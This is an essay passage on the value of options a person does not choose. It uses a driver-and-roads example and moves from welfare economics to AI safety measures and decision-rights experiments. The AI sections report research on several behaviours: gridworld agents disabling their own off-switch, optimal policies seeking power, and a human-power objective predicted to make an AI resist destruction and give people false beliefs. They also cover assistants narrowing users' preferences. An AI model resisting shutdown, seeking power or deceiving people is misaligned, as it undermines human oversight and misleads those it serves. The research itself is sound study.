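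Neither Arrow's measure nor Foster's gives weight to unchosen options when preferences can be predicted perfectly. Once everyone knows that the driver has the usual taste, Arrow's sum is 10 with or without B and C, and effective freedom becomes the indirect utility rule. Foster accepts that the value of unchosen options "is lost" in that case. Oddly, A alone now covers all three roads in his count, where it used to cover one. A driver who became certain of wanting A would therefore gain freedom even if no gate had opened, like Berlin's prisoner, who becomes free by ceasing to want to leave. This suggests that these rankings measure how useful a set of options is likely to be, which isn't quite the same as how free it leaves somebody.

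If the person might have any preference, effective freedom ranks one set above another only if the first contains the second, and Foster's count becomes the simple count of options that Pattanaik and Xu derived. Someone who counts options because they know nothing about what the driver wants should therefore stop counting as they learn more, unless they also think the number of options matters in itself.

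### Freedom as a means to unknown ends

Ian Carter compares freedom with money as part of an argument that freedom has *non-specific* value, which doesn't derive from the value of being free to do particular things. In *Grounding Equal Freedom*, he explains that the value of a set of freedoms depends partly on how much freedom it contains, and that we should measure this amount without considering how good the options are. He thinks a measure that gives better options more weight would record what those options are good for rather than the extent of freedom.

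Ignorance is one reason to believe in this kind of value, because if we can't tell which freedoms will matter, we have reason to want more freedom in general. In *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, Garnett (2015) lists five reasons for governments to stay neutral in disputes about value, adapted from Carter and the philosopher Gerald Gaus, and argues that they are also reasons to value liberty non-specifically. Perfect prediction by a controller would affect these five reasons differently.

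| Reason | Claim | Under perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Fallibility | Judgements about which options are good may be mistaken. | Lapses if the forecast covers later regrets |
| Progress | Everyone gains from what people discover by trying different ways of living. | Lapses if the forecast covers the discoveries |
| Knowledge | Even a true judgement about value isn't knowledge unless people can challenge it in practice. | Remains |
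| Autonomy | Acting on one's own value judgements is part of a flourishing life. | Remains |
| Reciprocity | Nobody may coerce others for reasons they reasonably reject. | Remains |

The conditions on fallibility and progress are hard to meet. A controller might know which road the driver will take without knowing whether that road is good for the driver. Garnett treats alternatives as insurance against such mistakes. For someone who feels sure that a blue car is the best way to travel, a train is better insurance than a red car, so variety matters more than number. But an open road B corrects the driver's mistake only if the driver discovers it and switches roads, and a controller that could foresee the discovery would have road B open in time.

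To account for progress, a controller would also have to forecast other people's experiments. FEE, a free-market foundation, publishes a version of the argument in which we rarely know who knows best, so we rely on many people's separate efforts to produce things we will want once we see them. A controller can learn very little about what those efforts will produce from how one driver ranks the existing roads.

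The economist Friedrich Hayek accepted the consequence. He wrote that "there would be little case for liberty" if people could know all their future wants, and that the case for freedom would largely disappear if we knew how people would use it. Econlib (2017) argues that this is badly overstated and that a strong case would remain even then. The last three reasons in the table support that reply, although they don't all help the driver. For example, someone who takes A because they think it best is arguably acting on their own judgement whether or not B is open. Reciprocity helps more, because the driver can still ask what justified the closure.

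It also matters whether the driver or the controller is uncertain about the driver's preferences. *Measuring Freedom, and its Value* (Cote, 2021) argues that options have "diagnostic value" because they help people to learn about themselves and improve their preferences. A driver who considers the coastal road and turns it down may find out how much they care about arriving early. The driver doesn't learn this just because the controller already knows it, so the option keeps its diagnostic value even when the controller can predict the choice, at least until the controller shares what it knows. This value benefits the driver, so a welfarist can count it, but it depends on the driver having something left to learn.

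Some people would value the options even if nobody had anything to learn. Pellegrino (2014), in *The Importance of Liberty Is Not in Its Value*, describes two contented Communists in the 1970s. Rose lives in New York and could do ten different things with her life, while Vasilij lives in Moscow and can only be a Communist. Both want to be Communists, and the other nine options have no value. Pellegrino finds it plausible that Rose's life is better, and since neither of them will change their mind, flexibility can't be the reason. (A Moscow dictatorship may, however, prompt the judgement by other means than the number of options.)

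Pellegrino nevertheless rejects Carter's explanation. He argues that if the amount of freedom has value whatever the options are, then for any set containing something worthwhile, there is a larger set of worthless options that is better. He also complains that the value of freedom would cancel out the value of the options, but this is unfair to Carter, who says that both kinds of value matter. The first objection is harder to answer, though it assumes that more freedom keeps adding value without limit.

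Pellegrino's alternative is that freedom adds no value itself but allows other things to have value. A political commitment, for example, may be worth less if the person had no alternative to it. This view would still hold if predictions were perfect, because predicting Vasilij's convictions doesn't give him an alternative to them. But it gives the driver little reason to want other roads kept open, since a commute doesn't seem to become worthless when only one road is open.

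Foster likewise separates a person's opportunities from the process that leads to a choice, and his rankings cover only the opportunities. He imagines a graduate called Jill whose society removes most occupations from her options because it considers them unsuitable for women. Even if she ended up in the job she would have chosen freely, he thinks the flawed process might change how we judge the outcome. This kind of objection doesn't depend on uncertainty about what Jill wants.

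### When the unchosen option does harm

Everything so far assumes that an extra option is at worst useless. The economists Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, consider a person who in the morning prefers a vegetarian lunch but will crave a hamburger at noon. If both are on the menu, she may resist and eat the vegetarian dish, but resisting is unpleasant. She would be better off in a restaurant that served no hamburgers, although she never eats one. They value a set S as follows:

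U(S) = max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y)

Both x and y range over the options in S. The function u ranks options as the person would if she could commit herself in advance, and v measures how tempting each one is. She picks the option with the highest u + v. The cost of self-control is the difference in v between the most tempting option and the one she picks.

Suppose road B passes a bakery that the driver is trying to avoid. Road A has u = 10 and v = 0, and B has u = 7 and v = 2. With both open, u + v is 10 for A and 9 for B, so the driver takes A, but the temptation of the bakery lowers the driver's welfare by 2, to 8. Closing B raises it to 10. The driver's ranking is unchanged and the driver takes A either way, so closing B is an optimum-preserving restriction that makes the driver better off. If B had v = 5, the driver would give in and take B, ending up with 7, so B would no longer be an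 unchosen option.

Older models, beginning with one by the economist Robert Strotz, treat temptation as a change of preference between morning and noon. Removing the hamburger then pleases the morning self at the expense of the later one, so it is not a clear gain. Gul and Pesendorfer avoid this by giving the person a single, unchanging ranking of menus, in which temptation makes a menu worse. Their conclusion that she is unambiguously better off without the hamburger still depends on judging her welfare by that ranking, which she forms in the morning before she is hungry.

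The model can't show that freedom is worthless, because one of its axioms, Set Betweenness, rules out the opposite result. The axiom requires that if S is at least as good as T, then the two combined are no better than S and no worse than T. Kamala's pair of films, which is better than either film alone, violates it. Gul and Pesendorfer also acknowledge that temptations might accumulate, so that two menus combined could be worse than either.

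In Dekel and colleagues' model, a person can want flexibility in some circumstances and commitment in others. Suppose the driver who dislikes road A one day in five has only roads A and B, and resisting the bakery on B lowers the value of each usual day by 2. With both roads open, the expected value is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 7 = 7.8. With only A it is 8.4, so the driver gains from losing B permanently. If resisting the bakery lowered the value by only 1, the expected value with both roads open would be 8.6, and closing B would be a mistake.

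A controller that knows the driver's taste each morning can do better than either policy by opening only A on usual days and only B on the others. The driver then gets 9.4 and has no temptation to resist. In Kreps's model, a perfect predictor could at best match the value of leaving every road open. When some roads are tempting, it can exceed that value by closing them, which gives a welfarist a positive reason to want them closed.

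This works only if the driver knows that B is closed, because a driver who thinks it is open still has to resist it. A secret closure, like that of the locked tennis court, would bring no relief. The driver can also ask for the closure, as the drinker did when he gave away his key, in which case the gain in welfare doesn't require a controller that decides for itself. Laboratory experiments can test whether people will pay to have tempting options removed.

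## Measures of human options in AI research, in simulation and in use

If a traffic controller's objective includes only traffic flow, keeping roads B and C open for a driver who takes A does not raise its score. To change that, its designers would have to add a quantity that falls when those roads close. AI researchers have proposed several such quantities since 2005. Most measure a machine's own options, because their inventors wanted to motivate machines or make them cautious. Applying them to people takes more than replacing the machine with a person in the definition.

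### Measures of a machine's own options

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced the oldest of these measures, *empowerment*, in 2005. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the idea, defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors register later. Channel capacity comes from the theory of communication, where it means the most information that a noisy line can reliably carry. Here the agent "transmits" by acting, and the state of the world is what arrives:

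empowerment = max I(A; S′)

I(A; S′) is the average number of bits that observing the later state S′ reveals about the action A. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains that an agent has zero bits if its actions make no difference, and log2 N bits if it has perfect control over N distinguishable outcomes. The driver therefore has log2 3, or about 1.58, bits with three roads open and zero bits with only road A open.

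The driver's preference for A doesn't affect these figures. A driver with a favourite road wouldn't transmit 1.58 bits, because that would require picking a road at random every morning. But empowerment depends on what the driver could transmit, so it falls when unchosen roads close.

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) mentions studies in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when empowerment was high. This is some evidence that empowerment reflects something people care about. But people in a control task are trying to use their controls, whereas the driver never tries to use B.

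Safety researchers later wanted to stop machines from doing damage that nobody had thought to forbid. One proposal, *relative reachability*, penalises an agent for making states less reachable than they would have been if it had done nothing. A robot that breaks a vase is penalised because it can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) defines a state's reachability as the highest expected value of γ^N that the agent can achieve, where N is the number of steps needed to reach the state and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. A state one step away scores γ, and a state that the agent can never reach scores 0.

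Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, used goals instead of states. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a main goal and a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Before taking an action a in state s, the agent works out

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

where Qᵢ is the total discounted reward it could go on to collect by pursuing auxiliary goal i. It then scales this penalty, multiplies it by a caution parameter λ, and subtracts the result from its reward for the main goal.

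Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, small simulated worlds where an agent moves one square at a time. Each world offered an easy reward and a way to misbehave. The team compared the method with relative reachability and with a standard learner that pursued only the main goal.

| Gridworld | What the agent should not do | Standard learner | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
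|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Push a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Damage | Bump into a pacing human | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Correction | Disable its own off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Offset | Rescue a vase, then put it back in danger | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Interference | Stop a pallet that is on its way to a human | Passes | Passes | Passes |

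Relative reachability failed the off-switch test because it penalises only lost options, and an agent that avoids shutdown loses none. It failed the vase test because it compared outcomes with a world in which the agent had never acted. The vase would have broken in that world, so the agent collected its reward for saving the vase and then put it back on the conveyor belt. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it handled these two points as their own method did. A version of their method that learned without a model of its surroundings also failed the off-switch test.

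The agents used 30 random auxiliary goals by default, but as few as five were enough to prevent side effects. Turner and colleagues take this to suggest that an agent able to pursue one goal tends to be able to pursue others. If so, a machine can protect options without information about what they are for.

However, the penalty depends on what the machine can do. The traffic controller receives a large penalty for demolishing B and C, because it can no longer achieve any goal that needs those roads. It receives almost no penalty for lowering gates that it can raise again a moment later, even though the driver can't get through.

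*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the approach by allowing scoring functions other than Q-values and adjusting λ while the agent is running, which gives a guarantee about how often undesirable outcomes occur in the long run. In principle, a designer could choose scores that describe what the driver can do, but would first need a way to measure that.

Turner also worked on a measure called POWER, which is roughly the best value an agent can attain from a state, averaged over many goals it might have. Kreps's model of flexibility takes a similar average over possible tastes. If each road's value is a random number between 0 and 1, the best of three roads is worth 0.75 on average and a single road 0.5. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) proves that states with "more options" have more POWER and that keeping options open tends to be optimal. These results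 help to explain why a machine might collect options for itself, but they give it no reason to leave any for the driver.

### Counting the goals a person could attain

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that penalties for side effects take the agent's perspective and that empowerment has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals. They propose that an AI system should instead maximise a measure of human power.

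In their framework, a goal is a set of states in which a person would have what they want. The AI doesn't try to find out which goal the person actually has. It needs a list of possible goals and a model of how the person would behave when pursuing each. From these it calculates a capability C(g) for each goal g, which is the discounted probability that the person would attain g if they tried. The person's power is then

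I = log2 Σ C(g)^ζ

The parameter ζ must be greater than 1, and Heitzig and Potham suggest 2. A person who can attain any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits of power.

For the driver, let the possible goals be getting to work by A, by B and by C, and ignore discounting.

| Roads open | Best value for the driver | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 10 | 1.58 |
| A and B | 10 | 1 |
| A | 10 | 0 |
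| B and C | 7 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 0 |

Closing B and C reduces the driver's power from 1.58 bits to 0, but the best value stays at 10. A controller that maximised this measure would score higher by leaving both roads open, even though the driver never takes them.

As the last two rows show, Heitzig and Potham's measure, like Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule, does not depend on which roads the driver likes. Their neutrality axiom makes power depend on how many goals a person can attain and how surely, whatever those goals are. The measure can therefore show that the driver has lost options, but we would need the driver's ranking to tell whether the best one was among them.

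The measure accounts for reliability, unlike a simple count of options. Suppose A is always open, but B and C are each open on a random half of mornings, so a driver who wanted either would get it with probability 0.5. With ζ = 2, the sum is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, which is 0.58 bits. If B were always open and C always closed, the sum would be 2, which is 1 bit, so adding one road that is always open increases the measure more than adding two that are each open half the time.

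The results also depend on the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list may divide some goals more finely than others, and that somebody could manipulate it. If the two lanes of road A count as separate goals, the driver still has 1 bit after B and C close. They suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal instead, but the results then depend on how finely the AI's model divides the world into states. With either method, a dominated road such as D, with its pointless ten-minute stop, can add as much power as the coastal road.

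### When fewer options mean more power

Heitzig and Potham's measure allows for human error, so an extra option can lower a person's measured power. Suppose a driver is only e (about 2.72) times as likely to take the road they want as any other given road. With two roads open, the driver takes the intended one 73 per cent of the time, and with three, 58 per cent. With ζ = 2, the driver's power is 0 bits with one road, 0.10 with two and −0.01 with three. A controller maximising this driver's power would therefore close one of the three roads. If it could only keep all three open or leave just one, it would slightly favour leaving one.

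More generally, if the ratio is e^β, the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), or about 19 for β = 3 and ζ = 2. Heitzig and Potham count this limit as an advantage, because an AI that maximised empowerment would offer people as many options as possible and might overwhelm them. But the limit also means that concern for people's power can itself be a reason to remove options. Closing a road here spares the driver some wrong turnings, rather than the effort of will that the driver was spared when the road past the bakery was closed in the model of temptation.

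The measure also extends to several people. The AI adds up 2^(−ξI) over everyone and tries to keep the sum small, where ξ sets how heavily inequality counts. With ξ = 2, a person who can attain n goals for certain contributes 1/n². Closing C raises the driver's contribution from 1/9 to 1/4, and then closing B raises it from 1/4 to 1. The second increase is over five times the first, so losing the last alternative matters more under this measure, as it does under Locke's definition of liberty.

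The measure strongly protects a person's last alternative. Suppose four drivers have two roads each. With ξ = 2, closing one driver's second road counts as a net loss even if the controller opens a thousand new roads to each of the other three. Heitzig and Potham admit that such strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but they think the idea of minimal individual rights can justify it.

Heitzig and Potham also predict how an AI with this objective would behave in small models. It would ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible, and make binding commitments so that people could plan around it. It would usually let people pause it but prevent them from destroying it, because destroying it would permanently end its help. It might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them attain more goals. An AI that protects its own survival along with people's options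 would do little to reassure anyone who thinks a kind master still takes away freedom. These predictions are theoretical, and Heitzig and Potham plan to test the approach in a later paper.

One of Heitzig and Potham's suggested extensions would undo their measure's protection of options the driver would not choose. The AI could start out ignorant of people's goals, learn about them, and weight each goal by its probability. If p is the probability that the driver wants A, the weighted sum is 1 with all roads open and p with only A, so closing B and C lowers the measure by −log2 p bits. The reduction is 1.58 bits at p = 1/3, 0.32 at p = 0.8, and zero at p = 1. The measure therefore gives weight to unchosen options only as long as the AI disregards what it knows about the driver. A designer who wants to protect those options has to make the AI disregard that knowledge, and needs a reason other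 than uncertainty for doing so.

### Influence that serves no goal

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that a machine that maximises a person's empowerment without considering their goals can leave them unable to attain any. In its example, a person has one of four possible goals, and a robot must choose between two arrangements. In the first, the person can flip any of seven switches, but the robot blocks all progress towards the goals. In the second, the switches are frozen and the person can attain whichever goal they have. Over three steps, the first arrangement gives the person 9 bits of empowerment and the second about 3.7, so a robot that maximised empowerment would choose the first.

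A person can therefore gain options while losing everything they might care about. For example, a controller could close all three roads and give the driver a dashboard with a hundred coloured lights to switch on and off. Heitzig and Potham's measure avoids this problem if the list of goals excludes patterns of lights.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also consider *goal revelation*, how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. It can be high when different goals lead to different outcomes, even if people don't get what they want. Suppose there are two goals, and the machine achieves the one a person pursues 90 per cent of the time. If the machine then swaps the goals, so that anyone who pursues the first gets the second and vice versa, goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits, but the chance of success falls from 90 per cent to zero.

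They then compared the measures in simple random environments. They simulated 50,000 states, each with eight actions and five possible outcomes, and treated every outcome as a possible goal. The person's empowerment averaged 0.585 bits and goal revelation averaged 0.497 bits. A lower bound on revelation, calculated from the person's power to attain goals, averaged 0.274 bits. The researchers also divided the states into groups of fifty and found the best state in each group by each measure. The best state was the same for empowerment and revelation in 57.8 per cent of groups, and for revelation and the lower bound in 41.8 per cent.

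These simulations make the measures more likely to agree, because they contain no useless switches and no swapped goals. Even so, machines that maximised different measures would often choose different states. The simulated people always pursue their goals rationally, and no machine acts on the scores. The results show how the measures relate to one another, but not how an AI system trained on any of them would affect a person's options.

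### Does serving people's intentions reduce their options?

Many AI researchers aim for *intent alignment*, meaning that a system tries to do what its user intends. A perfectly intent-aligned controller would know that the driver wants A and make sure the driver gets it. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that such systems would gradually take away people's control over their lives, even if they were truthful and sought no power for themselves. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

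1. An intent-aligned system chooses the action that it expects people to judge best in light of what they intend.
2. What people intend depends partly on what happens to them, including what the system does.
3. Simple and predictable wishes are easier to satisfy than varied ones.
4. So a system that is good at satisfying people's wishes will tend to simplify them.
5. People won't reliably notice, because they can feel in control when they are not.

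Step 4 assumes that making people's wishes simpler raises the system's score. This is not the case if designers score the system only by the wishes people had at the start. The argument is strongest for systems that learn from people's latest reactions, as many do.

Mitelut and colleagues define a person's agency as the sum of the values of the goals available to them, where each value reflects how good the goal is and how able the person is to achieve it. If we use the driver's ranking for these values, closing roads B and C reduces agency from 21 (10 + 7 + 4) to 10. The drawback of a plain sum is that a large gain in one goal can make up for the loss of others. If the controller closed B and C but improved A until it was worth 25, agency would rise from 21 to 25.

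To prevent this, Mitelut and colleagues multiply a goal's new value by a penalty factor if that value has fallen. But if closing a road reduces its value to zero, multiplying it by the factor still gives zero. As written, the formula can penalise a controller for making B slower but not for closing it. Subtracting a penalty for each lost goal would fix this, though someone would have to decide how large the penalty for losing an unused road should be.

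The simulations involve a person who repeatedly chooses among four actions. In the first simulation, one action gives a reward of 1 every time, the second gives 4 a quarter of the time, the third gives 10 a tenth of the time and the fourth gives 100 a hundredth of the time. All four average 1, and the person chooses among them at random. An AI watches and estimates what each action is worth, giving more weight to recent rewards. Although the person has no preference, the AI's estimates favour some actions over others at any given moment. Over ten runs of 10,000 choices, the AI ranked the first action best 23 per cent of the time, the second 28 per cent, the third 31 per cent and the fourth 18 per cent.

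In the next simulation, the value of each of the four actions to the person drifts at random, with no AI involved, and the person keeps choosing all four about equally often. Mitelut and colleagues then add an AI that recommends the action it thinks the person values most and slightly raises that action's value. Each increase is only 1/200 the size of the random influence, but the person ends up choosing one action almost exclusively. An AI that knows only the person's original values has a similar but weaker effect. A hard limit on how far the AI can change values preserves more of the choices, a result the paper calls trivial.

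The nudges matter more than their size suggests, because they add up in one direction while random changes partly cancel out. Over 10,000 steps, random changes of size 1 typically move a value by about 100, while a steady push of 0.005 per step moves it by 50. The push also reinforces itself, since the AI recommends whatever the person has come to value most. The simulation shows how a small, persistent influence can narrow what somebody chooses. It doesn't show that real systems exert such an influence, because its designers built the influence into the simulation.

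The simulated person also keeps all four actions throughout, but by the end no longer wants three of them. In the road example, this matches the campaign that persuades the driver to prefer C, rather than the closing of B and C. The person collects much more reward than without the AI, at least by the new values. Mitelut and colleagues also describe a case closer to a road closure, in which a superintelligent AI removes squares from a mouse's world until only what the mouse needs to survive is left, but this is an illustration that they did not simulate.

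Removing options can also change what people prefer. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people form preferences partly by interacting with their surroundings, and that tools change which actions seem available to them. A driver whose navigation system stops showing the coastal road may eventually stop wanting to drive along the coast. The restriction, which at first left the driver's objective unchanged, would then have changed it. Kanwal and Tran conclude that designers should govern how AI systems shape people's preferences, instead of treating those preferences as fixed targets.

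When Mitelut posted a summary of *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* on a forum, a commenter objected that people value having several good options, so an AI that learned human values would learn to preserve them. Mitelut replied that human values are flexible, so an AI that balances agency against other values could gradually reduce it, and that designers should protect agency separately. In the driver's case, the objection holds only if the driver likes having B open. If the driver doesn't care about B, an AI that serves the driver's values has no reason to preserve it. Separate protection would cover that case too, but it would sometimes override what people want.

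The summary also cites a 2021 framework by Franzmeyer and colleagues as a possible starting point. In it, an "altruistic" agent helps a "leader" whose goals may be unclear by trying to increase the leader's options. Mitelut thinks researchers must first settle how a well-meaning system should represent what is good for people, and that training alone won't settle this.

### What 1.5 million conversations can reveal

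In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million real consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Other Claude models screened and rated the conversations, so the researchers did not have to read them.

They define a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that the person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. In one example, a person is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince them that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into ranking economic needs above nature, or draft a public comment that misrepresents their position.

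Because a transcript rarely shows what somebody truly values, the researchers mostly rated the *potential* for these three distortions. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common, appearing in 0.076 per cent of conversations (about one in 1,300). Severe potential for distorted value judgements and for distorted actions each appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

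The researchers also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as a user who sent a message drafted by Claude and then wrote "it wasn't me". They found distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. They found no distorted value judgements, but point out that people may never notice such a change or may not return to report it.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, potential disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not say why. Different people may have been giving ratings, or users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment thumbs-up more often than average.

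To test whether training on human preferences would correct the problem, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts that invited disempowering answers and generated 32 responses to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then selected responses with a preference model, a system that scores answers during training, in this case for being helpful, honest and harmless. Stronger selection did not change the rate of disempowering answers much. The model that graded the answers was noisy, so the true effect may be smaller than measured.

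The study also covers only one company's assistant and treats each conversation in isolation. The classifiers' ratings were usually within one severity level of human raters', which is accurate enough to show broad patterns but not precise rates. The conversations are a year old, and newer models may behave differently.

The definition of situational disempowerment matters more to the driver's case than any of these limits. Sharma and colleagues write that the same person might at different times be a prisoner, a millionaire or a seriously ill patient, and could be empowered within each situation. A prisoner who understands his circumstances and acts on his own values is not situationally disempowered, however few options he has. The same is true of a driver who knows that B and C are closed, authentically prefers A and takes it.

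Their treatment of lost skills has the same implication. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered under their definition, even though that person has lost an option. The study was designed to find changes in people's beliefs, values and actions, so its low rates are not evidence about how often AI systems remove options. Sharma and colleagues list how AI narrows the actions available to people among the subjects for future work.

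### What a record of lost options would have to contain

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues offer a way to monitor how much control users retain, using two statistics from records of use. One is how often people attain the goal they were pursuing. The other is how many goals on a list each episode satisfies, whether or not the person intended them, which shows how often people would succeed by chance. The larger the gap between the two success rates, the more people's goals must be affecting what happens.

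Suppose a third of the town's drivers want each road. With all roads open, everyone succeeds, compared with one in three by chance, and the method guarantees at least 1.58 bits of goal revelation. If B and C close and everyone has to take A, only a third succeed, which is no better than chance, and the guarantee falls to zero. So the method can detect the closures if some people wanted the closed roads.

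If every driver wants A, all of them succeed both before and after B and C are removed. The records are identical, so no statistic calculated from them can be used to detect the loss. The guarantee wouldn't apply here anyway, because it assumes that all the goals on the list are equally common. The closures that are hardest to object to on welfare grounds also leave no trace in people's behaviour.

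A useful record would therefore need information from outside the log of what people did:

- **The options before and after the change**, described at the same level of detail, so that two lanes of one road don't replace two lost roads.
- **The result of trying them.** A gate that drops only when a car approaches looks open in every record of a driver who never turns towards it, so somebody has to attempt the journey.
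- **The person's ranking before and after**, to show whether the best option survived and whether the system changed what the person wanted.
- **Who else might reasonably want the lost options**, to separate a coastal road from one with a pointless barrier.
- **What removed each option, and who can restore it**, to separate a demolished road from a closed gate, and a town's own decision from a controller's.

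Conversations with an assistant contain little information about the options people have. If somebody asks where to have dinner and the assistant recommends three restaurants, the transcript doesn't show which others it left out or whether it would have suggested them to someone with different tastes. If a fourth restaurant has stopped taking telephone bookings because most customers now book through assistants, the transcript won't show that either.

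Researchers could find some of these losses by using test users who pursue goals that real users rarely have. Test users can also state their goals openly, which would reduce the privacy problem that restricted Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts. But a test user can only establish that an option has gone. Researchers would have to learn from a particular person whether their best option survived and whether they mind losing the others.

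## Experiments in which people lose or pay for options

One way to learn whether people mind losing options is to see what they will give up to keep them. In economists' laboratory experiments, participants take home the money they earn, so paying for an option costs them real money. The sums are usually a few euros or dollars.

### A minimum that lowers what people give

*The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) reports an experiment with a two-player game. An agent chooses how much to do for a principal, and doing more costs the agent money. The principal first decides whether to set a minimum, which rules out the lowest amounts, or leave the agent free to choose any amount. Most agents did less when the principal set a minimum. If agents cared only about money, they would have done as little as allowed, and a minimum could only have helped the principal.

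Suppose an agent would give 30 points to a principal who set no minimum, and the principal rules out anything below 5. This removes only options the agent would not have chosen. The agent can still give 30 but now gives 20, because the minimum changed what the agent wanted to do.

When Kosfeld and Falk asked agents how they felt about the minimum, most of those who had reacted badly said they saw it as a sign of distrust. An agent can resent distrust without valuing the ability to give 3 points. The experiment shows that removing such options can have consequences, but it doesn't show that people value the options they lost.

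One could also say, following Pettit's view of drawbacks, that the minimum replaced the agent's best option with a different one. Giving 30 points to somebody who trusted you is different from giving 30 to somebody who required you to give something, and an agent who cares about the difference can no longer do the first. On either description, to establish that a restriction preserves someone's optimum, a controller has to know both that their favourite action is still possible and that they will still want to do it once they hear about the restriction.

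The principal can lose from this too. Suppose seven agents in ten would freely give 30 points and the other three nothing, and that any minimum makes those seven cut their gifts to 20, or to the minimum if that is higher. A minimum of 5 then gains the principal 15 points from the selfish three but loses 70 from the others, while a minimum of 25 gains 75 and loses 35. Kosfeld and Falk likewise found that the principal's payoff did not simply rise or fall as control increased.

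Other researchers have had mixed success in repeating the result. *Hidden Costs of Control* (2010) describes three repetitions of the low and medium minimums with 364 subjects from ordinary pools of student volunteers. The findings largely conflicted with the original ones, and the hidden costs were mostly small. Later experiments found the drop in some versions of the game but not in others, such as when the minimum binds both players. So a restriction on unchosen options can change what people do, but these experiments don't show that it usually does.

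Distrust is also unusually easy to see in the game, because a particular person chose to impose the minimum. Drivers who never learn that B and C have closed have nobody to resent. But if they learn that the controller closed those roads because it distrusts drivers, they might stop letting other cars merge on road A, and then even a pure welfarist would have a reason to regret the closure.

### What people pay to decide for themselves

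People who want to keep control of a decision usually expect a better result from it, so wanting control doesn't show that they value it for its own sake. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, developed a method for separating these two reasons for wanting control.

In the first part, a principal and an agent each pick one of two risky projects and a level of effort. Effort is the percentage chance that the project will succeed, and whoever makes the decision pays for the effort. The principal also states the lowest effort from the agent at which she would hand over the decision. At that level, keeping control and giving it up should be equally attractive to her.

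In the second part, the researchers turn those two situations into ordinary lotteries without telling her where they came from. For each, she states the smallest certain payment she would accept instead. If she cared only about the payoffs, she would name the same amount for both. If she names more for the lottery that represents giving up control, keeping control must have been worth the difference to her.

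*On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, 2020) reports a repeat of the experiment and gives a worked example. A principal chooses an effort of 50 for herself and would accept an effort of 40 from the agent. If she keeps control, she has an even chance of 195 or 75 points. If she hands over the decision, she has a 40 per cent chance of 190 points and a 60 per cent chance of 100. If she would accept 140 points in place of the first lottery and 160 in place of the second, control is worth 20 points to her.

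Bartling and colleagues found that a large majority of their Swiss subjects valued decision rights beyond the benefits those rights brought. Neri and Rommeswinkel (2018) report in *Decision Rights* that this extra value was higher when more money was at stake and when the two players' interests were more closely aligned. The second result is surprising if people keep control because they fear what the other player will choose, since a player with similar interests is more likely to choose what they want.

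Ferreira and colleagues ran the experiment in France and Japan and analysed data from 274 principals. To find out why people value control, they varied who or what would decide if the principal did not. It was either another participant, a computer program with no second person involved, or a program deciding on behalf of a person who could only wait for the result. Their estimates imply these average values of control, in points.

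| Who decides if the principal does not | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 41 | 19 |
| A program, with nobody else involved | 37 | 41 |
| A program acting for a passive person | 42 | 31 |

A hundred points were worth €2.50 in France and 300 yen in Japan, so the French averages come to about a euro. People valued the lotteries that represented giving up control 13 to 25 per cent more than those that represented keeping it, depending on the country and the version. The difference was positive for 89 per cent of subjects. Those who valued control highly in one of the ten rounds tended to do so in others, which would be unlikely if they had been answering at random.

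If people wanted control mainly to escape another person's decisions, control should have been worth less to them when a program would decide. In France it was worth nearly as much, and in Japan about twice as much. However, the separate Japanese estimates for independence from others and for power over them were only weakly significant. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the motive is self-reliance, which they define as the desire to carry out one's own decision.

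This makes the experiment hard to cite in support of non-domination, because the principals paid to avoid giving control to a simple program, which has no will of its own. They may also object to domination, but that can't explain this payment.

The program was also a poor stand-in for a helpful AI system. It always picked the project that paid its own side more and chose its effort at random, and the principals knew this. The result shows that people will pay to keep a decision from a machine that isn't designed to help them, but not what they would pay if the machine reliably acted on their preferences.

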